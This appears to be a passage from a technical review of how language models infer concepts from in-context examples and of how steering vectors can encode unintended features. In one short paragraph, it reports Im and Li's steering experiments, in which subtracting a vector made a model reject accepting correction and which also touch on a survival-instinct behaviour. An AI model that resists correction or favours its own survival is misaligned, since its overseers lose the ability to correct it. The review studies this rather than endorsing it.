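Si and colleagues then asked for labels on 1,200 new texts for which the two rules disagree, such as positive reviews of restaurants. All 1,200 are separating inputs. If $D$ is this set of texts, $f(x)$ the label that the model gives to text $x$, and $h$ one of the two rules, the model's accuracy on that rule is

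$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the model's label matches the rule's and 0 otherwise. A model whose labels match the sentiment rule on 900 of the 1,200 texts has an h-accuracy of 0.75 for sentiment and 0.25 for subject matter. The two figures always add up to 1 because there are only two labels and the rules assign different ones to every text. A figure of 0.5 means the model has no overall preference. Neither figure measures whether the model is correct, since the 16 examples support both rules equally.

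Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both generally labelled reviews by sentiment, even when length, the final punctuation mark or the word "food" predicted the labels just as well. When the labels matched both the toxicity of a comment and another feature, such as the religion it mentioned, neither model clearly used one more than the other.

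The base and instruction-tuned models differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The base model tended to use shallow features, such as the number of shared words, while the instruction-tuned model used the logical relation. Further training had changed which concept the model took from the same examples. A researcher who steers a base model and scores the output with an instruction-tuned one can't assume that they share a bias, even if they come from the same model family.

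### Moving a model away from its preferred concept

Si and colleagues also tried four ways to make each model use a feature other than the task's usual label, such as a review's length instead of its sentiment. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", stated the rule in an instruction, added an explanation after each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones that only the intended rule labels correctly. The table shows the average h-accuracy for the intended feature with the original prompt, and the change in percentage points from each method.

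| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 examples | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples separate the rules | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where eight of the 16 examples contradict the rival rule and so exclude it from the version space. Even so, text-davinci-002 followed the rival rule on about 48% of the test texts. Adding separating examples to a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will drop the concept they exclude. Explaining the intended rule to this model worked better than giving it these examples.

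The results also varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. Meaningful label words raised text-davinci-002's h-accuracy from 28.7% to 95.5% when the intended feature was whether a text came from a government document or a work of fiction, but lowered it from 27.3% to 22.8% when the intended feature was sentence length. Sentence length is one of the four features that the eight notes share, and a judge with a similar bias might hardly detect it.

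Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous sentences in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, whereas Si and colleagues had no human participants. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. After two labelled sentences and an instruction with the crucial category blacked out, people mostly had to guess which feature counted and scored about 50%. But when the label depended on whether a sentence contained "not", people were right every time, although the examples fitted another rule equally well. The models showed no such preference for the negation rule.

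With up to 20 labelled sentences, text-davinci-002 identified the intended feature more reliably than the human participants did, though both did worse than an ideal learner that answers correctly as soon as the examples rule out the alternative. Tamkin and colleagues then trained the base model further on 272 ambiguous sets of examples from four of their six tasks. After this training, it did as well as text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks, while training on unambiguous versions of the same data did not improve it. The model apparently learned from the ambiguous sets to use later examples to resolve the ambiguity.

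### Later tests with other features

The GPT-3 results are old, and later researchers have mostly looked for biases in other tasks. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested a Gemini model, a Claude model and GPT-4o on toy objects. The researchers might label a green cube "dax" and a yellow sphere "fep", then ask which label fits a yellow cube. People tend to go by shape in such cases from an early age. The models generally did too, more strongly when they saw photographs than when they read descriptions.

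The feature mentioned first in a description had extra influence. The models relied more on colour when given "An object that has color red and shape cube", and more on shape when the order was reversed. Both versions contain the same information, so the wording of an example can change the concept a model infers from it. When Allen and colleagues described three objects of the same shape and colour, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the label to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour. They used the narrowest concept, much as o1-mini did after a single number.

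A model can also give the right answer for an unintended reason. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people on 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, states the rule and applies it to a new grid. When the models received the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 7% of people's.

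In one puzzle, the intended rule was to keep the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed listing the least frequent colour codes in numerical order and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. Claude could use this rule because the text version of the puzzle replaced colours with numbers. People saw pictures, so some of the difference between people and models may come from the format. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. Even so, the example shows that a model can pass a test case using the wrong concept when that concept and the intended one give the same answer.

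The models made the opposite error when they saw the grids as images. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%, so it sometimes identified the rule but failed to apply it. The models' rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times as text, each model's rules stayed in the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) across all three runs for only a little over half of the puzzles.

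In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested what models learn from training rather than from prompts. People and six fairly small models learned an invented verb, "blorked", from active sentences in which white things blorked red things. These sentences fit both the rule that white things come first and the rule that white things do the blorking. In a passive sentence, such as "the ___ has always been blorked by the ___", the two rules put the white thing in different blanks.

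People placed the nouns by their role about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, but the models did much worse on the passives. The models succeeded only when the nouns suited an existing verb, as when people blorked drinks, which fits "sip" or "gulp". This suggests that the models relied on the meanings of known words, while people used a more abstract grammatical pattern. The largest of the six models had 2.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models.

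### From prompts to steering vectors

Suppose the person who picked the eight notes shows them to a friend, puts them in a judge model's prompt and builds a steering vector from them. The friend may focus on the first few notes and think the concept is life by the sea. The judge may infer a short rule, such as "first-person accounts of a loss". The vector may make a model write short sentences. These experiments make the first two outcomes plausible, because they show people and prompted models inferring different concepts from the same examples, but they are much weaker evidence about the vector's effect.

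A model that reads examples in a prompt can compare them with one another and reject a rule that one of them breaks. The usual steering vector is a difference of means, and computing it involves no such check. Steering also has no obvious counterpart to the refusal to generalize from a single example, since a vector built from one pair of texts still changes what the model writes next. Prompting and steering both depend on how the same model represents text, so a feature that dominates in a prompt, as sentiment did for GPT-3, might also make up a large part of a vector, though none of these experiments tested that.

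Most of these studies ask for a label or a yes-or-no answer about a text or number that the researcher supplied, so each response has to favour one rule or the other. A steered model instead writes freely, and one passage can have short sentences, understate a loss and mention the sea, each to a different degree, so a single h-accuracy can't describe it.

The evidence applies most directly to a judge that reads the exemplars in its prompt and decides whether a new text belongs with them, which is almost exactly the task that Si and colleagues set. The concept such a judge measures may depend on the label words, the instruction and how each exemplar is described, even when the exemplars stay the same.

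## What the mathematics of steering vectors shows

A difference of means is simple enough that algebra can explain much of what it does, and the algebra reveals two ambiguities. First, many vectors can have the same effect on what a model writes, so the output doesn't determine the vector. Second, a single vector can carry several features that the exemplars share, which leaves the target concept undetermined. The first ambiguity doesn't make the concept uncertain, because vectors that produce the same output on every prompt express the same concept.

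### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no steering vector is the only one with its effect. They start from the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. If $x$ is the prompt, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ a small strength, the logits $o$ change roughly in proportion to the vector:

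$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o(x, 0, 0) + \alpha J(x)\,v$$

The first term on the right is the unsteered output. $J(x)$, the Jacobian, is a table of numbers that records how much each logit changes when each activation rises slightly. Now suppose that some vector $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same logits as steering with $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ can be added too, which makes infinitely many equivalent vectors. Mathematicians call the set of all such $v_0$ the null space of $J$.

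For example, a model could have three activations and two logits, with the first logit equal to the first activation and the second logit equal to the second activation. Adding either (2, 1, 0) or (2, 1, 5) to the activations raises the first logit by 2 and the second by 1. The 5 has no effect because neither logit depends on the third activation.

The proof assumes that a null space exists. In a real model, the Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every activation dimension, so it has far more rows than columns, and its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer one from evidence that outputs respond strongly to relatively few directions. That evidence more directly supports the existence of directions with little effect than of directions with none.

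If a researcher also uses the steering vector to detect the concept, as in the AxBench comparison, adding an invisible component $v_0$ can greatly change the detector's score even when it doesn't change the steered output.

### Tests on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer. They built a mean-difference vector for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each vector came from 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend. Classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. To compare two vectors, they used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

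In one test, they added a random vector at right angles to $v$. Over ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Sampling noise alone would give $d$ an average size of about 0.11 for two independent sets of 100 outputs, so the addition had little detectable effect on the classifiers' results.

In another test, they compared the mean-difference vector with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). Yet the difference between their effects, $d$, was below 0.27 in every case. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and $d$ was 0.19.

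A small $d$ doesn't establish that two vectors are equivalent. An equivalence test sets a tolerance in advance and requires the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. With 100 independent outputs from each vector, the 95% interval extends about 0.28 on either side of the estimate. A measured $d$ of 0.19 would then be compatible with a true $d$ of 0.47, which is outside a tolerance of 0.2.

Two vectors can also have similar scores because neither changes the trait much. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the mean-difference vector with the unsteered model, but do not report this comparison for the principal component. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same calculation could just as easily have returned the reversed vector, with a cosine of +0.54. If the component controls sentiment, reversing it should reverse the effect.

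Im and Li ran that check on other behaviours with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On questions about whether an AI should accept correction, the model chose the accepting answer 62% of the time whether they added or subtracted the first principal component of the activations. With the mean-difference vector, it chose that answer 90% of the time when they added the vector and 16% when they subtracted it. On questions about refusing requests, the corresponding figures were 66% and 64% for the principal component, and 90% and 20% for the mean difference. The models and traits differ from Venkatesh and Kurapath's, but these results make it risky to assume that a principal component steers at all.

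### What happened to the logits

Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far the logits moved, which doesn't depend on a classifier. For formality in Llama, steering with $v$ moved them a distance of 119 from the unsteered output, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them a further 64. A vector in the null space would not have moved the logits, but across the two models and five traits, the added vector moved them between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as $v$ had.

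They point out that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits even further, by 137 in the same example. But replacing $v$ removes one vector and adds another, so we should expect a larger shift. If the effects of the two vectors are at right angles, the distance would be $\sqrt{119^2 + 64^2}$, or about 135, by Pythagoras' theorem. This calculation doesn't assume a null space.

Their explanation is that part of a random vector reaches the output but changes it in scattered ways that don't consistently push any trait. This is plausible and fits the classifier results, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the proof does, because a formality classifier may give two texts the same score even when steering has made one of them mention the sea.

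Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space is also weak. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that these varied along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. If they took one activation vector per prompt, the 200 vectors could not have varied along more than 199 dimensions in any model. Also, the directions in which activations vary may not be the ones that affect the output, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify the connection.

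Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, provide better evidence that much of a vector can be irrelevant to a measured effect. They steered four models on multiple-choice questions about social norms and identified the directions that most affected the choice between answer letters. The part of the steering vector along those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect on that choice, while the rest kept 1.0%. But that remainder might still change what a model writes when it answers freely.

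That split also shows how two effective vectors could have a cosine of −0.54. Suppose they have equal length and the same visible part, which makes up a fraction $s$ of each vector's squared length. Their cosine is lowest when their invisible parts point in opposite directions, which gives $s - (1 - s)$, or $2s - 1$. A cosine of −0.54 therefore requires $s$ to be at most 0.23. A visible share of 15.4% would allow it, so the sentiment result is possible, though the tests don't establish it.

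### A component can be invisible on some prompts only

The Jacobian depends on the prompt. In the small example, suppose that on another prompt the second logit equals the third activation instead of the second. Adding (2, 1, 0) then raises that logit by 0, while adding (2, 1, 5) raises it by 5. To be invisible on every prompt, $v_0$ has to lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, and each new prompt may rule out more directions.

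Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that prompts share a null space because the model's weights determine it. This is an assumption about the weights, and their results give some reason to doubt it. When they repeated the comparison in three prompt settings, Cohen's $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the prompts most like those used to build the vector. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits, but $d$ is divided by the spread of the scores, so higher variance should tend to lower it.

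Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimated how many directions affect the output when many prompts are taken together. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B on general text, their estimate was about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions, which would leave only a small shared null space. They expect far fewer on a narrow task. The estimate is indirect and very uncertain. Its interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than twice the actual number of dimensions. Still, the result suggests how a vector could seem equivalent to another on a narrow set of prompts but behave differently on a varied one.

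A more direct check would be to find the weakest directions on some prompts and measure their effect on others. This looks feasible because *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) includes 768 exact Jacobians from a middle layer to the last for each of four models, computed on 96 prompts that range from Swahili encyclopedia articles to Python code.

Such a check would have to measure predictions as well as logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the last step of a model, which turns activations into logits. The directions that moved the logits least changed the predictions most per unit of movement. Treating weak directions as null could therefore discard some that affect predictions.

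### Vectors from different training runs

Researchers can also find a steering vector by training it, adjusting its numbers until the model does a task well. Wang, Engels and colleagues (July 2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The model had to learn a numerical function, such as division by four, that appeared only under a meaningless codename. They added the vector wherever the codename appeared and repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

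The five vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed greatly from the obvious alternative, the activations for the function's real name minus those for the codename, which also worked well in early layers. So a low cosine is weak evidence that two vectors steer a model toward different concepts. But two vectors that succeed at the same task aren't necessarily interchangeable, since they might have different side effects.

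A difference of means has no random starting point, so the eight notes and a fixed contrast set always produce the same vector. The ambiguity about which concept the vector represents comes from the texts.

### One vector with several features

To apply Jorgensen and colleagues' account of averaging to the eight notes, suppose that each feature of a text adds its own fixed vector to the activations. Let $a$ be the vector for short sentences, $b$ for an understated loss, $c$ for the sea and $d$ for the first person. If $\mu$ is the offset common to all texts and the text-specific remainders average out, the mean over the notes is

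$$m_E = \mu + a + b + c + d$$

Generic contrast texts with none of the four features have the mean $m_C = \mu$, so the steering vector is $m_E - m_C = a + b + c + d$. If the contrast texts are also in the first person and about the sea, their mean is $\mu + c + d$, and the steering vector is $a + b$. The sea has disappeared from the target without any change to the exemplars. Other contrast sets give other results:

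| Contrast texts | Steering vector from the same eight notes |
|---|---|
| Generic texts with none of the four features | $a + b + c + d$ |
| First-person texts about the sea | $a + b$ |
| First-person texts about the sea, in short sentences | $b$ |
| Understated first-person accounts of a loss, in long sentences and set inland | $a + c$ |

So the contrast set defines the target as much as the exemplars do. The contrast set in the last row removes the understatement, which may be the feature the person cares about.

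In general, the steering vector contains each feature's vector multiplied by the share of exemplars that have the feature minus the share of contrast texts that have it. If half of the contrast texts are in the first person, the steering vector contains $0.5d$. If seven of the eight notes mention a weekday and no contrast text does, weekdays get a weight of 0.875, although the eighth note proves that they aren't part of the concept. If the contrast texts tend to end cheerfully and the notes don't, cheerfulness gets a negative weight, and the vector steers the model away from it. Averaging eight independent remainders still leaves about 35% of their typical size.

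Subtracting Jorgensen and colleagues' average over general text would therefore leave the sea in the vector. Zhang and colleagues' neutral answers to the same prompts would probably also be about the sea, so using them as the contrast would remove most of it. Someone who knew which features were incidental could choose contrast texts that share them, but the person who picked the eight notes can't say which those are. Choosing such texts would amount to partly describing the target.

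The contrast set also determines which texts the steering vector is meant to shift. Im and Li's result about the best constant shift applies only to contrast texts and does not cover texts that already have the desired feature. On questions where their unsteered model already favoured the desired answer, adding the vector lowered that answer's probability by 44 percentage points for accepting correction and by 53 for a survival instinct.

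### A test with a planted topic

The additive account predicts that an incidental feature will enter the vector if it is more common in the exemplars than in the contrast texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this by skewing the topics of the examples. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Each steering vector was the mean activation for the target concept minus the average of the mean activations for all the concepts.

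With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, so it pointed mostly toward the topic. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the part of the vector along the topic direction, the score rose to 0.583. This strongly supports the additive account, at least for a broad topic. It also shows on a small scale how a vector can come to encode the wrong task, which later experiments confirm. However, the repair required topic labels.

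Their own method doesn't need those labels. It keeps only the directions along which activations for the target concept vary more than those for the other concepts. With the skewed data, it scored 0.543, and its cosine with the topic was 0.071. The method works when the other concepts' texts vary in the same incidental ways as the exemplars. It has its own inductive bias, toward whatever those other texts lack. If the comparison texts for the eight notes varied in how much they understated things but never mentioned the sea, the method could discard the direction for understatement and keep the one for the sea.

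The additive account is also only an approximation. Understatement might look different in a note about the sea than in one about an office, and the four feature vectors may differ in length. Their effects depend on the prompt, because the change in the logits is $Ja + Jb + Jc + Jd$ and $J$ varies with the prompt. The same vector might bring the sea into a story about a holiday but only shorten the sentences in a tax letter.

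### When the features can be separated

Different data could separate the four features. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) prove that pairs of texts can reveal the separate concept vectors even if nobody labels what changed within each pair. The method subtracts one text's activations from the other's, then looks for a set of vectors that can rebuild all these differences using as few vectors as possible for each one. Under the theorem's conditions, unlimited data yield the true concept vectors, but not their order or scale.

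The preference for few vectors is needed to identify the true ones. Suppose two features have vectors $a$ and $b$. The vectors $a + b$ and $a - b$ can rebuild every difference that $a$ and $b$ can, so accurate rebuilding alone can't identify the true pair. But a difference of $a$ alone needs only one vector from the true pair and two from the other, since $a = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$. Pairs of texts that differ in one feature at a time therefore reveal the separate vectors. If the two features always change together by the same amount, the single vector $a + b$ can rebuild every difference, and the data can't show how to split it into $a$ and $b$.

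Most of the theorem's conditions fail when each of the eight notes is paired with a generic text:

| Condition | The eight notes paired with generic texts |
|---|---|
| Activations are a linear function of the concepts | Assumed in the additive account, but not established |
| The vectors of the changing concepts are independent of one another | Plausible for four features |
| The differences extend in as many independent directions as there are changing concepts | Fails: the four features contribute only $a + b + c + d$ |
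| For any two concepts, some pairs change one without the other | Fails: all four features change in every pair |
| The sizes of the changes vary continuously | Fails if a text either has a feature or lacks it |

A small case shows why the last condition matters. Suppose features are either present or absent, and pairs that add both $a$ and $b$ are more common than pairs that add $b$ alone. Describing the data with $a$ and $a + b$ then takes fewer vectors on average than describing it with $a$ and $b$, so the method would select the wrong set. If the amounts vary, a difference such as $2a + 3b$ is not a multiple of $a + b$, and the advantage disappears. Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker but more technical condition would also be enough.

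Pairing the notes with one another doesn't help. The four features that all eight share cancel from every difference, so the method could find only how the notes vary. More notes of the same kind would have the same problem. A better set would pair one note with a version that replaces the sea with a car park, another with a version in long sentences, and so on.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from Gemma-2-2B, using a score that equals 1 when the learned directions match the labelled concepts perfectly. On a word dataset with two correlated concepts, where at most one changed in any pair, the method scored 0.90. The best ordinary sparse autoencoder, which looks for a few active directions in single texts instead of in the differences between pairs, scored 0.58. On more natural data the method scored only slightly higher than the autoencoders, with 0.76 against 0.74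 for truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal. They worked mainly with the last layer, where the linear assumption has the best theoretical support, but steering usually works best in the middle layers.

Even complete success would give the person separate vectors for short sentences, understatement, the sea and the first person, with no indication of which one they meant. Joshi and colleagues suggest steering with each vector in turn and reading what the model writes. This suits someone who can recognise the target but can't describe it. The choice still depends on that person's judgment, because the theorem gives no reason to prefer $b$ to $c$.

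## Controlled experiments in which a steering vector learned another concept

The additive account predicts which features a steering vector will contain, but not which of them will control the output. To find that out, researchers have to specify a rival concept and test the vector on inputs where the two concepts call for different outputs. Two studies from August 2026 did this with tasks whose answers a program can check. In both, the vector had learned the wrong concept but still passed the tests that researchers usually run.

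### Vectors for shifting a month

One of the studies, a forum post, used a calendar task in which the model is given a month and has to name the month that comes $k$ months later. If $k$ is 3, the answer for March is June and the answer for November is February. The researchers ran the task on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, for all twelve shifts from 0 to 11.

They built a vector for each shift from few-shot prompts. Each prompt listed several months paired with their shifted counterparts, then ended with a month without its answer. In such prompts, some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry a summary of the task to the last token. The researchers found the heads that most affected the answer and averaged their outputs over many prompts to get a function vector, a kind of steering vector that represents a task. If the vector for a shift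 of 3 works, adding it to the activations makes the model answer "May" when the prompt contains only "February".

This construction has no contrast set. The model also reads all the examples together, so it can compare them before anyone extracts a vector.

The researchers repeated the procedure with six sets of months: all twelve, a set of nine, January to June, July to December, January to April, and September to December. Every prompt contained the same number of examples, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated months more often. The average number of distinct months in a prompt fell from 8.6 for the full set to 3.0 for the four-month sets.

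### Three checks that the wrong vectors passed

Researchers usually check three things about a function vector, and the vectors from all six sets passed:

- **Task performance.** The model has to do the task when it sees the examples. On whichever shift it found hardest, its accuracy was 0.38 with all twelve months and 0.83 with January to June. It wasn't copying answers from the prompt, because it did as well on months that the examples left out.
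- **Stability.** Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts should be nearly the same. Their cosine similarity was 0.98 for the full set and slightly over 0.99 for the smaller sets, so less varied prompts gave more stable vectors.
- **Causal effect.** Adding the vector should improve the model's answers when it sees no examples. Even the set with the worst vectors raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

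When the researchers read the answers, they noticed that many of the vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever the value of $k$. They measured this with a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{correct answers} - \text{adjacent months}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A margin of +1 means that every answer is correct, and −1 means that every answer is an adjacent month. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, 15 are adjacent months and 35 are neither, the margin is 0.35. The researchers left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which the correct answer is an adjacent month or very close to one, and averaged the margin over the other nine.

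| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy on the hardest shift, with examples | Margin of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

With the September to December vectors, 95% of the answers were adjacent months, split almost evenly between the month before and the month after. The vectors also failed on the months in their examples. When the researchers asked about September, October, November and December, every answer was an adjacent month.

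Average accuracy tripled because the average includes shifts for which a vector that learned the wrong task still produces the correct month. With no vector and no examples, the model repeats the month in the question, which is correct only for a shift of 0, so its accuracy is 1/12, or 0.083. A vector that moves the answer to an adjacent month can also be correct for shifts of 1 and 11, since eleven months later is the same calendar month as one month earlier. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25, close to the measured 0.26.

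The researchers then tried to make the faulty vectors work with 672 combinations of layer and strength. None gave a positive margin, and the best reached 0.00. Changing the strength multiplies every part of a vector by the same number, so it can't restore a missing part or enlarge a weak one relative to the rest. Changing the layer could have helped if the vectors were good but had been added in the wrong place. No layer helped, which suggests that the vectors were at fault.

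### Why fewer months might change the task

The post's explanation can't be complete. It suggests that three distinct months leave the task underdetermined, so the vector defaults to a familiar task close to it. But for a shift of 3, the example "March, June" rules out "name an adjacent month". The model also did the right task when given the same prompts, so it had inferred the intended concept, and the extracted vector failed to capture it.

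Another finding from the post suggests a possible reason. The vectors for the twelve shifts shared a main component that made up 80% to 95% of each vector, while the size of the shift appeared as a small correction. If less varied examples weaken that correction, what remains might be a general push toward nearby months. The researchers didn't test this.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, describe how a function vector forms from the examples in a prompt. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2B, they restricted the relevant attention heads to one example at a time and recorded each resulting vector. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine of at least 0.925. The weights depended on how informative the examples were. An example such as "cut, cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while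 "go, went" fits only the past-tense task. In one test with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the heads' attention when the model processed each example separately, and 61% when it could use earlier examples to process later ones.

In a sum of this kind, whatever the examples have in common adds up. Nine examples with only three distinct months have more in common than nine with eight distinct months, so the vector may retain more incidental content. This is a plausible link between the variety of examples and vector quality, but Wang and colleagues didn't study shifts of months or vary how often an input was repeated.

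The month study covers only one model and one family of tasks, and only one of its extraction methods worked. The researchers also tried a method that reads the model's hidden state directly, but it failed to produce the intended task even with all twelve months. They chose the rival concept after seeing the answers, though that choice is unlikely to explain an effect as large as −0.94.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment doesn't separate the number of distinct months from their position in the year. All four sets with negative margins are unbroken runs of months, such as January to June. Most months in these runs have both neighbours in the set, which might favour "name an adjacent month". Testing six months spread over the year, such as every second month, would show whether the number alone matters. Sets of the same size also gave different margins, so the choice of months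 has some effect.

### A label in place of a logical judgment

In the month study, the vector encoded too little of the intended task. Imbalanced data can instead make a vector encode something that always accompanied success. The logical inference task in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, by Zhangdie Yuan and Andreas Vlachos, is a clear example.

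Each item gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows or "contradiction" if it can't be true. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, answered "entailment" almost every time. On a test of 16,384 items, it correctly identified 99.7% of the entailments and none of the 4,957 contradictions. On a larger test, 12 of 18 models recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions.

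Yuan and Vlachos tried to fix this with a steering vector. They took the mean activations at layer 13 of 16 over items the model got right and subtracted the mean over items it got wrong. According to an appendix, the successes were 100 contradictions from few-shot prompts and the failures were 100 contradictions the model had missed. Every success therefore ended with the word "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment".

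This is a label-outcome confound: the outcome (success or failure) and the label that the model wrote always changed together. In the notation of the additive account, let $r$ be the vector for recognising a contradiction and $l$ the vector for writing "contradiction" instead of "entailment". The difference of means is then

$$v = r + l$$

and nothing in the data shows how large $r$ is. It could be zero. Elsewhere the paper describes the successes as mostly entailment items, which would make the vector point toward "entailment" instead. The appendix fits the results better.

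When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on rules that involve contradictions, accuracy on those rules rose to 100% and accuracy on the others did not fall. This doesn't show that the repair worked, because a model that always wrote "contradiction" on those items would also score 100%, and they never added the vector on the other rules.

### Cross-Rule Transfer

Yuan and Vlachos designed a test for this problem, which they call Cross-Rule Transfer. It applies the vector to rules that the model already handles well and that use the same two labels. A vector that improves reasoning should leave those answers alone, while one that pushes toward a label should spoil them. The test has four steps:

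1. Run the unsteered model on every family of rules and keep those on which it reaches at least 95% accuracy.
2. Add the steering vector on every item in those families, without first checking what kind of item it is.
3. Measure the new accuracy, count how many wrong answers use the label that the vector was meant to restore, and test whether the change is statistically significant.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the vector as a general repair. If it falls sharply and most of the errors use that label, classify the vector as a label bias.

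Llama qualified for the experiment with 99.6% accuracy on 500 entailment items. With the vector, its accuracy fell to 40.4%, and in all 298 errors it labeled an entailment as a contradiction. Five random samples of 500 items gave nearly the same result. A vector from the first principal component of the activations gave only slightly higher accuracy, 44.2%. On relevant items from MNLI, a collection of more natural sentences, a vector built in the same way reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

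Most of this would not show in overall accuracy on the benchmark, which fell only from 69.6% without the vector to 68.3% with it, because newly correct contradictions almost balanced newly wrong entailments. The causal check in the month study had a similar weakness, since both averages combined cases that favour the rival concept with cases that count against it.

The paper gives conflicting results for weaker steering. According to the text, no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But a table lists 100% accuracy, apparently on the whole benchmark, at every strength tested from 0.25 to 1. The drop to 40.4% occurred at a strength of 1.5.

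Even if the table is right, the vector could be a label bias. Suppose the model's score for "entailment" exceeds its score for "contradiction" by 5 points on true entailments and by only 1 point on contradictions. Adding 3 points to "contradiction" everywhere would then make every answer correct. The model's scores already separated the two kinds of item, and the bias would only move the threshold between them. Such a vector would pass Cross-Rule Transfer, so a pass can't show that a vector improves reasoning. A failure like Llama's is stronger evidence, because it shows that the vector changes the label on items where it shouldn't.

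### Comparison with a plain logit bias

Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with an intervention that contains no reasoning. They added 3 to the logit of the target label, having tuned this constant to match the shift that the vector produced. When they used it only on rules that involve contradictions, this logit bias also reached 100% with no harm elsewhere. It scored 68.3% on the whole benchmark, the same as the vector.

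The two interventions also gave identical scores on three other reasoning tests of 100 items each. Llama's accuracy was 50%, 71% and 54% without steering, and 50%, 29% and 46% with either the vector or the logit bias. On each test, the accuracies before and after add up to 100% because the model went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". The match shows that a plain bias is enough to explain the results, but not that the vector and the bias work alike in other respects, since any intervention that caused this switch would produce the same scores.

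Better evidence comes from where Yuan and Vlachos added the vector. It recovered every contradiction when they added it only at the token where the model writes its label, and none when they added it only while the model wrote out its reasoning.

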